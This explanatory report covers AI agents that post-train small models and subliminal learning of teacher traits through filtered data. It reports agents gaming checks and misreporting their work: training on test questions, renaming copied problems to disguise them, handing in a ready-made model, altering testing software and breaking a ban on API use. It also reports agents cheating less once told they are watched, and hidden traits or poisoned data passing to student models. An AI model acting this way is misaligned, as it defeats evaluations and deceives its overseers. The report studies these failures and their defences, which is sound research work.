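To find out which tools mattered, Yu and colleagues removed them one group at a time and had the agent train Qwen3-4B again. The score was 32.6% with the full set and 26.7% with only ordinary tools. Removing the data tools lowered the score to 29.1%, removing either the testing tools or the log lowered it to about 24%, and removing the training tools lowered it to 20.2%. An agent with only part of AutoTrainess could therefore do worse than one with only ordinary tools. The parts may depend on one another, although some of these differences could be due to chance. The log seems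 to have helped the agent keep track of its files. Without it, the share of testing commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 19.6%.

Yu and colleagues also classified what the agent changed at each step. In the first two hours, it mostly matched its prompts and data to the format of the test. Later it wrote more synthetic examples and examined individual errors. Choosing data that resembled the test led to an improvement in 8 of 26 cases. The agent experimented more than those in the original paper. It trained on pairs of better and worse answers 35 times, but only one of those attempts led to an improvement.

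In AutoTrainess, the agent receives 15 randomly chosen test examples after each test, along with the correct answers and the student's replies, and uses the errors to plan new training data. AutoTrainess tells the agent to remove leaked test material from that data. But Rank and colleagues consider writing training data to fix specific test failures a subtle form of contamination, so they might not accept all of the improvement in scores as real.

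### The scores of November 2026

Claude Opus 4.7 overtook Opus 4.6, the previous leader, on PostTrainBench's public ranking on 24 April 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 models had far exceeded the March results, though on a changed version of the benchmark.

*RSI-Prime* (2026), a paper about training models to train other models, reports the new scores. They come from version 1.2 of PostTrainBench, which has no function-calling test, and cover only Qwen3-4B. GPT-6 Astra scored 50.81% and GPT-6.1 Sol 46.45%. Astra's score isn't directly comparable to the official versions' 51.1%, which is an average over four models and seven tests, so it doesn't show that the agent has caught up.

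A fair comparison is still possible, because removing function calling from the March weights and scaling up the rest reproduces both new totals exactly. The table applies these rescaled weights to the March results for Qwen3-4B with examples in the prompt.

| Test | Examples in the prompt, no training | Trained by GPT-6.1 Sol | Trained by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 9.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
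| Graduate-level science | 29.9% | 37.3% | 38.4% |
| Health advice | 21.8% | 43.9% | 43.1% |
| Programming | 67.7% | 59.5% | 84.5% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| Creative writing | 19.2% | 75.9% | 89.3% |
| Overall, six tests | 31.0% | 46.5% | 50.8% |

On the same scale, the untrained Qwen3-4B scores about 15.5% and the official version about 61%. The second figure is an estimate because calculating it requires subtracting a function-calling score that must lie between 89% and 100%. Astra closed a little over three quarters of the gap. In Yu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 with ordinary tools closed less than a third of it, even on the most generous assumption about its function-calling score.

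This result is much more impressive than those from March. Astra beat simple prompting by 20 points without help from function calling, and it did so on every test. Teaching the model the right format cannot explain the whole gain, because the examples in the prompt already show the format. Sol's results were less even, and its programming score was lower than the score from prompting alone.

Much of the remaining gap is in competition mathematics. The two official Qwen3 models average about 40% on AIME, while Astra's student got 21%. Prompting already worked better on Qwen3-4B than on the other base models, so Astra's success with it doesn't show that Astra would do as well with SmolLM3 or Gemma.

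In *TrainExplorer*, a weaker agent called Meta-Train, running on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, scored 30.0% with SmolLM3 and 23.0% with Gemma on the original seven tests. The official versions of the two models scored 44.8% and 46.6%. About nine tenths of the difference between Meta-Train's two scores comes from function calling, where its SmolLM3 got 92% and its Gemma got 6%. Leaving out a test that can move the total by more than six points makes the ranking of agents more dependable.

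### Which decisions the agents made

| Decision | Who makes it in PostTrainBench |
|---|---|
| Task | People, who assign one test to each run |
| Data | The agent, which may use anything except the test data |
| Measure of success | People; the agent may run the test but not change it |
| Base model | People, who assign one of four |
| Running the training | The agent, within ten hours on one chip |
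| Approving release | Nobody; an AI judge checks for cheating, and the model gets a score |

The agents make two of the six decisions, fewer than Pioneer Agent, which is also allowed to choose a base model and write its own test. This narrower role makes the scores comparable, but it also means PostTrainBench provides no evidence on whether an agent could write a good test for a task that has none.

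Like Fastino's rules in Pioneer Agent, AutoTrainess gives people back some control over data and training before a run starts. Engineers decide which training program to use, when to do a trial run and what the agent must check in its data, and nobody has to intervene during the run.

PostTrainBench doesn't include a decision about whether to release a model, and this matters most for the health test. In March, the small models trained by the best agent scored 18.8% on an easy selection of medical conversations, graded by GPT-5-mini. Such a model is harmless in a ranking, but a company using the same process for a real product would need someone to examine the answers, find out what the training had damaged, and have the authority to reject the model.

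## Rule-breaking by agents that train models

PostTrainBench's AI judge caught several agents breaking the rules. Among the agents that Rank and colleagues evaluated last, it flagged contamination 23 times, across five agents. Twelve of those flags came from the 84 runs of Claude Opus 4.6, the best scorer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Nobody had encouraged the agents to cheat. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking, raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose.

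### What the audit found

The judge, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex, decides whether the training data overlapped with the test and whether the agent used a forbidden model. Rank and colleagues describe several kinds of violation.

| What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|
| Trained on the test questions | MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 science questions and repeated them ten times |
| Presented test questions as synthetic data | Opus 4.6 copied programming problems and, in one case, changed the function names |
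| Shaped data around the test's failures | Opus 4.6 looked up which function-calling questions its student got wrong and wrote examples to match |
| Used a public dataset that contains test problems | Opus 4.6 trained on a programming collection partly derived from HumanEval |
| Submitted a ready-made model | Kimi K2.5 handed in the official version of Qwen3-1.7B after its own training had failed |

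These violations are not equally serious. A careful engineer could use a public dataset without knowing that it contains test problems, and AutoTrainess includes writing data to fix a student's errors on the test as a standard step. Renaming a problem's functions while keeping the rest is much harder to explain as an accident. The agents also labelled some of the copied material in their code comments, which presumably made the judge's work easier. An agent that left out such comments might escape notice.

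Eight of Opus 4.6's 12 flags for rule violations were on HumanEval, the programming test, where it had 12 runs. If each flag belongs to a different run, it broke the rules in two thirds of those runs. Flagged runs get the untrained model's score, so its 24.7% average on this test partly reflects penalties.

The written rules probably prevented more rule-breaking. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) reran the HumanEval task with a Claude agent after deleting four rules, including the ban on test data. The agent cheated in four of five runs, and in one of them a 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 99.4% after two hours. With the rules in place, the agent cheated in none of four runs, and a student of the same size reached 53.0% after ten hours. There were very few runs, and their time limits varied.

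The judge's two questions don't cover every trick. Gemini 3 Pro, an older model than the one with the clean record, once changed its student's configuration file so that the test program would use a different conversation format, and disclosed this in its final message. In early trials, one agent altered the testing software to raise its score. Rank and colleagues then tightened the instructions and introduced the judge.

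### A ban that the agent broke hours later

GPT-5.1 Codex Max was training Qwen3-4B for the creative-writing test. An OpenAI model grades the writing in this test, so the agent had access to OpenAI's service and was told to use it only for grading. About two and a half hours in, the agent noted that it could not use the service to generate data, and turned to public datasets. Several rounds of training then produced models that wrote garbled text. Around the seventh hour, the agent considered having an OpenAI model write 200 to 500 examples, ran a program to do so, and didn't mention the ban again.

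Rank and colleagues think that the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context, the limited amount of text that a language model can take into account. This is plausible, because the agent obeyed the rule while it was still referring to it. But hours of failure may also have made the agent more willing to break a rule that was still in its context, and one run isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Repeating the rule every hour in some runs but not in others would help to distinguish them.

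A safer remedy is to give the agent no usable access, for example by running the grader on another machine. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a test of agents that use tools, supports this approach. Simple changes to the agents' environment cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without lowering success on the tasks.

### Do abler agents cheat more?

Rank and colleagues' figures give little support to the correlation they see between capability and rule-breaking. They point out that the agent with the highest score also had the most flags.

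| Agent | Overall score | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 12 flags in 84 runs |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6% | No flags |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 13.8–17.8% | One substantive flag |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.3% | Cheating on four of the seven tests |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 9.5% | Flags on two of the seven tests |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost as high as Opus 4.6 and was never flagged. Kimi K2.5 scored less than half as high but broke rules on four tests. It had only 28 runs, so its violation rate was at least 14%, the rate for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had the most violations partly because it had three times as many runs.

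Rank and colleagues also write that the rule-breaking is not a case of weaker models cutting corners out of desperation. But Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made model and noted that all its training attempts had produced garbage. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a more capable agent can cheat more skilfully. Opus 4.6 picked out individual test questions, worked backwards from the errors of the model it was training, and tried to disguise a copied problem.

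The judge's mistakes could distort the comparison in either direction, as Rank and colleagues acknowledge. Its instructions treat unclear cases as violations, so some of the flags may be false alarms. It may also have missed violations by Gemini. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes tests of a similar judge. The models' developers planted contaminated examples in training data, and their AI judge caught 87.5% of them in one test and 79.1% in another. If PostTrainBench's judge missed one violation in five at random, it would miss three out of three less than 1% of the time. It is therefore unlikely to have missed more than one or two contaminated Gemini runs by chance, though it could have missed more if it consistently failed to recognize a particular method.

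Gemini's clean record doesn't mean it avoids cheating in general. Prasad and colleagues gave seven agents small prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the score on a visible test but fails on a hidden one. In one task, the same users or devices appear in both the training data and the visible test, so an agent can look up their past values instead of learning to predict. AI judges found cheating in 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 76% of Opus 4.6's.

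Newer models also show no simple link between capability and cheating. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has 25 scenarios, such as freeing up storage space without deleting another team's files. OpenAI reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer's training seems to matter more than the model's capability.

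Low rates of rule-breaking in a test may understate how often agents break rules elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task to tell the agent that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models that used almost no exploits on standard tasks used more on harder versions. Training a small model to write well in ten hours is hard, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke the ban only after honest methods had failed.

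### The function-calling wins after the audit

Two of the three cases in which an agent's model beat the official version were in function calling, where contamination was a known problem. The public copy of the function-calling test on Hugging Face has the test questions in a subset labelled "train". GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on them. Rank and colleagues count this as reward hacking, although they write that the agent often failed to recognise the questions as test data.

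This agent also achieved the 89% with Gemma. A flagged run could not have kept that score, so this one should have passed the audit. But Rank and colleagues don't identify the base model that stayed clean, so the win depends on the judge having caught every contaminated Gemma run. This agent's function-calling scores also vary widely, and some of the low ones may be penalties rather than failures to train. Two results at the untrained level of 1.5% and one at 89.4% would give exactly the reported average of 30.8% and standard deviation of 50.8 points.

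Opus 4.6 provides better evidence that an agent can teach function calling within the rules. It averaged 75.9% over 12 runs. A flagged run scores close to zero on this test, so at least nine of the 12 must have passed the audit. The large improvement over the untrained models therefore seems real, unless the judge missed a lot of rule-breaking. The wins over the official versions are less certain, and confirming them would require testing both models on new questions.

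*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared ways of training models whose earlier training data had included test questions. Supervised fine-tuning, which nearly all the agents used, inflated scores only on the contaminated test, while reinforcement learning also raised scores on a different test. A student model that had memorised the function-calling questions would probably be little better at operating a company's own software.

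### When the builder also writes the test

If a task has no ready-made test, the builder may write one itself, as Pioneer Agent can. The result can then be misleading even if the builder follows every rule.

Suppose a company wants complaints about double charges labelled "billing", but the builder mistakenly labels them "refund" in both the training examples and the test questions. The student learns the mistake and still gets full marks, because the test contains the same mistake. A judge that looks for copied test questions would find nothing wrong.

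Language models also tend to write weak tests for software. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a study called SWEPatchTest, in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct changes to a program and rejected incorrect ones. The figure would probably be higher for sorting messages, which is easier to test than repairing software. Still, it is a reason to have a person check the test before relying on its score.

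Downloading a public test avoids some of these problems, but the base model may already have memorised the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some public base models can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. An honest builder that picks the base model with the highest score may therefore pick the one that has memorised the most. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* warns of the same effect during training. Developers use test scores to decide which version of a model to keep, so contamination can lead them to keep a worse one, as well as inflating its score.

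### The best of eleven attempts

With an honest builder and a sound test, the score can still be too high, because the builder keeps the best of many attempts. Suppose that a student's true accuracy is 70%, meaning that it would get 70% right on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Its score on a test of 100 questions depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. The standard error, the typical size of this variation, is

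√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

Now suppose that the builder trains 11 students, as many attempts as Pioneer Agent made on ARC-Challenge with Llama, and that every one has a true accuracy of 70%. If their scores vary independently, the highest of the 11 will on average be about 1.59 standard errors above the true value:

70 + 1.59 × 4.6 ≈ 77

The builder reports 77% for a model that is no better than the other ten. Nobody has cheated, and the extra 7 points are luck. The table gives the average number of percentage points that luck adds for other numbers of attempts and questions.

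| Questions in the test | Best of 4 attempts | Best of 11 | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| 400 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the inflation. Further attempts raise it ever more slowly, but they never bring it down.

Inflation is usually smaller than this in real projects. The attempts are all tested on the same questions and tend to get the same ones right, so their scores are correlated. If the correlation between any two scores is ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce 7.3 points to 5.1. The attempts also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is normally real, but the builder can't tell how much from its own test.

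### A test set held by someone else

An examiner can correct for this by keeping a second set of questions that the builder never sees. The builder compares its 11 students on its own test and submits only the winner, which the examiner then tests on 100 new questions. The winner's luck on the old questions doesn't carry over, so its expected score is 70%. The measured score still has a standard error of 4.6 points, but it is about as likely to be too low as too high. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.4 points.

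This stops working if the builder can submit as often as it likes, because it can use the examiner's scores to choose its next model, and the hidden questions then become part of the selection. After 11 submissions of equally good models, the best score would again be about 7 points too high. Prasad and colleagues mention an attack that climbed a public leaderboard through repeated submissions alone. An examiner can prevent this by accepting only one final model or by using new questions each time.

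A hidden test can also expose cheating even if nobody recognises the method. This is valuable because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, as Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. In the task that Prasad and colleagues scored by accuracy, the median drop from the visible to the hidden test was 25 points in runs judged as cheating and half a point in the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so their verdicts are not independent of the drop. But a drop of 25 points is far more than luck in choosing among 11 attempts would normally produce on a 100-question test.

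Instructions to behave well are a weaker safeguard. When Prasad and colleagues warned the agents against such shortcuts, the share of runs with cheating fell only from 60% to 54%. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in most of the runs where they used it. Asking agents to log their experiments eliminated cheating in three out of three PostTrainBench reruns, but more than half of the runs in the larger experiment involved cheating even though all the agents were told to keep a log.

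Rejecting a bad model may not be enough if several agents share their work, as the copies of Claude in Pioneer Agent can. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents who could see it still cheated. An examiner should therefore keep rejected cheats out of the record that other agents read.

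Software can do some of the checking for rule-breaking. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build cheap systems for large workloads, blocks web pages that would reveal the test answers. A separate AI agent then reads the files from all 60 runs and marks each run as clean, contaminated or in need of human review. The people who run such a process still have to make sure that the agent being checked can't change the checking software's instructions or read its questions.

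Somebody also has to decide the right answers. For the customer messages, an employee who knows where double charges belong could label a few hundred real messages, perhaps in a day, and keep them on a machine that the builder can't reach. The builder could still choose the training data, the base model and the training settings. If the labelled messages have never been public, the base model is also very unlikely to have memorised them.

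## Subliminal learning: traits that pass from teacher to student

A student that passes a well-guarded test of sorting customer messages may still have picked up habits from its teacher that the test doesn't reveal. A reviewer can spot some of these habits by reading the training data, but reading doesn't help in a case that Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Their students acquired a teacher's traits from data with no apparent connection to those traits, an effect the researchers named subliminal learning. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

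### Owls in number sequences

The best-known experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's messages) to love owls.
2. This teacher continued lists of numbers, a task that has nothing to do with owls.
3. A program threw out every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
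5. They asked this student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal was.

The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, trained on number lists from a teacher with no favourite, did so 12% of the time. Training GPT-4.1 on numbers is therefore not enough by itself to make it name owls as its favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers, and the study included data made of step-by-step reasoning.

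In another experiment, the teacher had a harmful disposition, and the filter also removed numbers with negative associations. The student still gave harmful answers. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from the student's advice to a user who was fed up with her husband. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the student proposed eliminating humanity. These selected examples don't show how often the student gave such answers.

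The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phantom Transfer* that a Qwen model trained on data from GPT-4o acquired almost nothing. This result is a second control, because if the lists contained a hint that any reader could decode, a different model should have picked it up too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within the answers also destroyed the effect, so the teacher's preference for certain numbers can't be the whole explanation.

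Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that a favourite animal is a very simple trait. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) report in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* that nobody can now repeat Cloud and colleagues' main experiment exactly, because the fine-tuning service for GPT-4.1 is no longer available. Later work has used smaller open models.

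### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. It assumes that the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and that training then changes the teacher's parameters slightly. This change, t, is a list with one number for each parameter. The student then trains to match the teacher's outputs on some inputs, which may be unrelated to what the teacher learned.

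Let J be the Jacobian, a table that records how much each of these outputs changes when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's outputs have moved by about J t. If the student changes its parameters by s, its outputs move by about J s, and the gap it has to close is

½ ‖J s − J t‖²

The student begins at s = 0. One step of gradient descent, with learning rate η, takes it to

s = η JᵀJ t

To compare the directions of the two changes, multiply them:

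t · s = η tᵀJᵀJ t = η ‖J t‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's overall change. If the teacher's change was itself a small gradient step towards naming owls, the student's step cannot make it less inclined to name owls, up to the accuracy of the approximation. This holds although the student never saw a question about animals. (For a language model that trains on sampled text, the formula needs an extra weighting and holds only on average.)

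A network with two parameters shows how this works. Suppose the output on the number task rises by 1 for each unit of the first parameter and by 0.5 for each unit of the second, and the teacher's training has raised the parameters by 0.1 and 0.2. The teacher's output is then higher by 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. The student's step for each parameter is proportional to this difference times the parameter's effect on the output, which is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the first and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the second. If the second parameter also affects the student's favourite animal, that shifts too.

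The guarantee covers the teacher's change as a whole but not each trait in it. Suppose the output in the example falls by 0.25 for each unit increase in the second parameter. The teacher's output is then higher by 0.05, and the student's step is proportional to 0.05 and −0.0125. The product of this step with the teacher's change is still positive (0.0025), but the student's second parameter has moved in the opposite direction to the teacher's. Something like this may happen in practice. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers, the students became less likely to name those animals.

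The product can also be zero. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) finds that, in the one-step case, the guarantee is meaningful only if the network's internal features for the teacher's training example and the student's are related. If the teacher and student have different starting points, there is no guarantee, because the student has its own Jacobian and most of the gap between their outputs is unrelated to owls. If the models differ in size, their parameters don't correspond.

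The theorem covers only one training step, while real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps will still move the student toward the teacher. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested the limits of the result on small networks. They trained a teacher to recognize handwritten digits, then trained a student only to match the teacher's six meaningless extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to recognize digits almost as well as the teacher. As training moved the teacher further from the shared starting point, the student first improved and then got worse, because the approximation behind the theorem became inaccurate.

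A second experiment by Zhang and Chen is closer to ordinary distillation. They taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained the student to match only the teacher's answers about digits. A very narrow standard network passed on about 41% of the confusion, with a large margin of error. Wider ones passed on less, and a convolutional network, the usual type for images, passed on almost none. A simulated quantum network passed on about 95%. So even when the teacher and student share a starting point, the outputs the student trains on must reveal the change in the teacher for the confusion to pass on.

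The theorem also doesn't explain the owl experiment. A teacher with a system prompt has the same parameters as the student, so t is zero and the formula predicts no change.

### The steering-vector account

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that covers prompted teachers. A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Blank and colleagues computed a steering vector by subtracting a model's average activations under a neutral prompt from its average activations under a prompt such as "You love cats". Adding this vector to the activations of a model without the prompt makes the model behave somewhat as if it had the prompt.

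Blank and colleagues tested the idea in both the teacher and the student, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B. When they removed the steering vector from the prompted teacher as it wrote its numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference for cats. When they added the vector to a teacher without the prompt, the student did learn the preference. Training also shifted the student's activations in a direction increasingly similar to the teacher's vector, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the preference. The researchers do not claim to explain the rest.

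The vector makes the teacher talk about cats and slightly alters the numbers it writes, in ways that have no meaning to a reader. The filter removes the mentions of cats but leaves the altered numbers. The easiest way for a copy of the same model to reproduce those numbers is to learn the vector, and the love of cats comes with it. A different model represents cats by a different vector, which has different accidental effects on numbers. Consistent with this, adding OLMo's own trait vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

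This account also predicts which traits will pass. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. For some, such as raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the vector nor training on the numbers made Qwen favour the animal. Across the animals, the effects of adding the vector and training on the numbers had a correlation of about 0.75.

Adding one fixed vector to the activations is much like changing some of the model's parameters, so the theorem roughly applies to the prompted teacher. But the push that the theorem guarantees may be too weak to matter. In Blank and colleagues' language models, the effect appeared with Adam, a common method that adjusts the step size for each parameter, but not with plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem. With plain gradient descent, very large gradients in a few parameters outweighed the small, steady push towards the teacher's trait.

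### How reliable the effect is

van der Weijden and colleagues reran the animal experiment on open models and extended it. Each teacher wrote 30,000 answers, of which 10,000 went into training after filtering. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. It was stronger for politicians than for animals. A control version of Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and a student of a teacher that admired him did so in about 78%. Chess moves also carried traits, though less well than numbers.

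The training reduced the share of Qwen's replies that properly named one favourite animal from about 99% to about 50%, a side effect that an ordinary check might catch. Most of the other replies were neither clear answers nor refusals, and some expressed the preference outside the requested format. A student that has absorbed a trait this strongly may therefore just appear to be malfunctioning.

The setup matters even more than the model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect rises and then falls as the rank of the LoRA adapter grows, and that it disappears when training changes all of the model's parameters. The effect is strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It also depends on the system prompt. The table shows how often Qwen named the wolf after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with an adapter of rank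 32.

| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own ("You are Qwen…") | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT's ("You are ChatGPT…") | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

Without any training, the model named the wolf 8.9% of the time. In each column, the highest figure comes from the student trained with the same prompt. When Nief and colleagues switched off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, the preference mostly disappeared. The student had apparently learned to behave like its teacher when that word appeared in the prompt.

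They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of LoRA. That would be reassuring for most chatbots, whose makers train all the parameters, but less so for small task-specific models, because automated builders often use LoRA, as some did in PostTrainBench, and the finished model normally runs with the prompt it was trained on. LoRA also cannot be the whole explanation, since the small digit-reading networks didn't use it. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the GPT-4.1 result depended on LoRA.

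Because Ministral appeared immune, van der Weijden and colleagues suggested that the weakness may be avoidable. But a model that resists one training method may not resist another. Two Llama models showed hardly any effect under the standard method. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found that either of two small changes made the preference appear. One was adding 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt, and the other was training only the table that turns tokens into activations. Nobody seems to have tried either change on Ministral.

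### Putting the hidden trait into words

Hu, Koyejo and Potts observed that if a teacher with a certain system prompt wrote the data, no other prompt makes the data more probable, given enough data and no filtering. One can therefore keep the model's parameters fixed and search for the prompt that best predicts the data.

Searching all possible texts is infeasible, so the SALVE method first trains a "soft prompt", 128 lists of numbers that stand in for the tokens of a system prompt, to predict the data as well as possible. It then prompts the same model to repeat its system prompt in ordinary words. The model's answer is often wrong, so SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence, each time trying 64 continuations and keeping the four that best predict the data.

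Of the 20 prompts recovered from number lists generated by teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 named the right animal. One began by describing an assistant that has "a profound love for cats". An earlier method that also asks the model to put a soft prompt into words recovered the right animal in 17 of 20 cases. Seven other prompt-search methods never recovered the right animal, and many of their results were gibberish.

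SALVE also recovered the animal from data that had left the student unchanged, so the trait is present in the data whether or not a given student absorbs it. A reviewer might therefore use the method to examine a dataset before anyone trains on it. However, Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested only datasets built to carry a trait, and a single prompt may capture only the strongest influence in a dataset. Recovered prompts can also contain made-up material, such as a digression about carbohydrates in a prompt about flattery, so a reviewer would have to judge which parts to take seriously.

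### Transfer between different models

Draganov and colleagues studied a more typical kind of training data than number lists: answers to a broad mixture of everyday requests. The teacher that wrote the answers had a hidden liking for a person, country or religion. They removed every answer in which a keyword search or an AI judge found a reference to that person, country or religion. Students from other model families still acquired the liking. For example, GPT-4.1, Llama and Qwen models all learned it from Gemma's answers. Students trained on answers from a neutral teacher showed almost none of it.

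In tests with three more students, the share of answers naming the teacher's favourite ranged from 6% to 96%, depending on the model and the favourite. The trait passed on much more strongly through open-ended requests, such as writing a story, than through requests with only a few reasonable answers.

Draganov and colleagues' effect probably has a different mechanism from the one in the number lists. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that paraphrasing the data destroys the ordinary subliminal signal, whereas their effect survived it. Draganov and colleagues tentatively suggest that all language models learn similar associations from human writing, so faint patterns of wording point different models towards the same thing. Some of the answers that their strictest filter removed fit this explanation well. For example, a teacher that loved the United Kingdom listed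 "bin liners" among things people forget for a party. A reader can spot that weak hint, but thousands of still weaker ones may have remained in the data.

### A frontier teacher and a small student

The students in the earlier experiments mostly started from different models than their teachers. Llama-4-Maverick taught Qwen3 models to select tools, and Pioneer Agent trained a small Llama on reasoning from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The theorem doesn't guarantee transfer in such cases, and the number experiments found little of it. A company that uses a leading commercial model to write training data for a small open one is therefore fairly well protected against subliminal learning.

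This protection is missing when the two models share a starting point. Developers may choose a shared starting point deliberately, because distillation often works better when the student starts from parameters derived from the teacher's, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* points out. It can also happen unnoticed. Agents in PostTrainBench mostly took their data from public collections, and a public dataset may have been generated by a fine-tuned version of the model the agent is training. Oskar Hollinsworth of the research organisation FAR.AI, who reviewed the *Nature* study, told Live Science that an attacker could exploit this by publishing useful training data written by a model with a hidden goal. He thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest companies.

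When teacher and student are different models, the breadth of the data seems to matter most. A teacher that only picks between "billing", "refund" and "delivery" has little room for the faint patterns that Draganov and colleagues describe, compared with one that writes customer replies or pages of reasoning. But short answers don't protect against the effect when teacher and student are the same model. Van der Weijden and colleagues expected it to weaken when they cut the numbers from three digits to one, but it became stronger.

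The student's abilities also limit the harm an inherited trait can do. A keyword spotter like those Aizip makes cannot express an opinion. But a 4-billion-parameter language model with an adapter for customer messages can still hold a conversation, so a trait from its teacher could show up if a customer asks about an unrelated topic.

Ordinary imitation needs no hidden signal and works between any two models. If the teacher gives in to every customer who complains loudly, its example replies show this, and the student learns to do the same. This is probably the greater risk for most companies, but it is also easier to deal with, because a person who looks for the problem can see it in a few dozen replies.

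### What filtering can guarantee

A filter can guarantee a property of the data if a program can check that property exactly, such as that every answer is one of three labels, or that no training example shares a long run of words with the test. These checks cannot guarantee anything about how a student trained on the data will behave. Cloud and colleagues, as quoted in Futurism's *Devil in the Details*, concluded that filtering "may be insufficient to prevent this transmission, even in principle".

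Filtering is difficult because a trait can lie in how often things occur, with nothing wrong in any single example. Suppose a neutral teacher ends 10% of its lists with a 7 and an owl-loving teacher ends 11% that way. A filter that checks one list at a time has no reason to reject a 7. But 10,000 lists from the owl-loving teacher would contain about 1,100 final sevens instead of 1,000, and that difference is more than three times the typical chance variation of 30. Real differences seem to be subtler. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's lists from neutral ones, it scored 0.53 on a scale where guessing gives 0.50. The student, or a method like SALVE, can combine thousands of examples that are individually useless as evidence.

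Draganov and colleagues gave filters a harder test by telling an AI judge exactly what the hidden trait was and how the data was made. The judge flagged less than 6% of the examples in each dataset, and students trained on the rest still acquired the trait. Having another model paraphrase every answer weakened the effect in most cases but did not reliably remove it. The same kind of judge did catch more obvious tampering, so filters are still useful against cruder problems.

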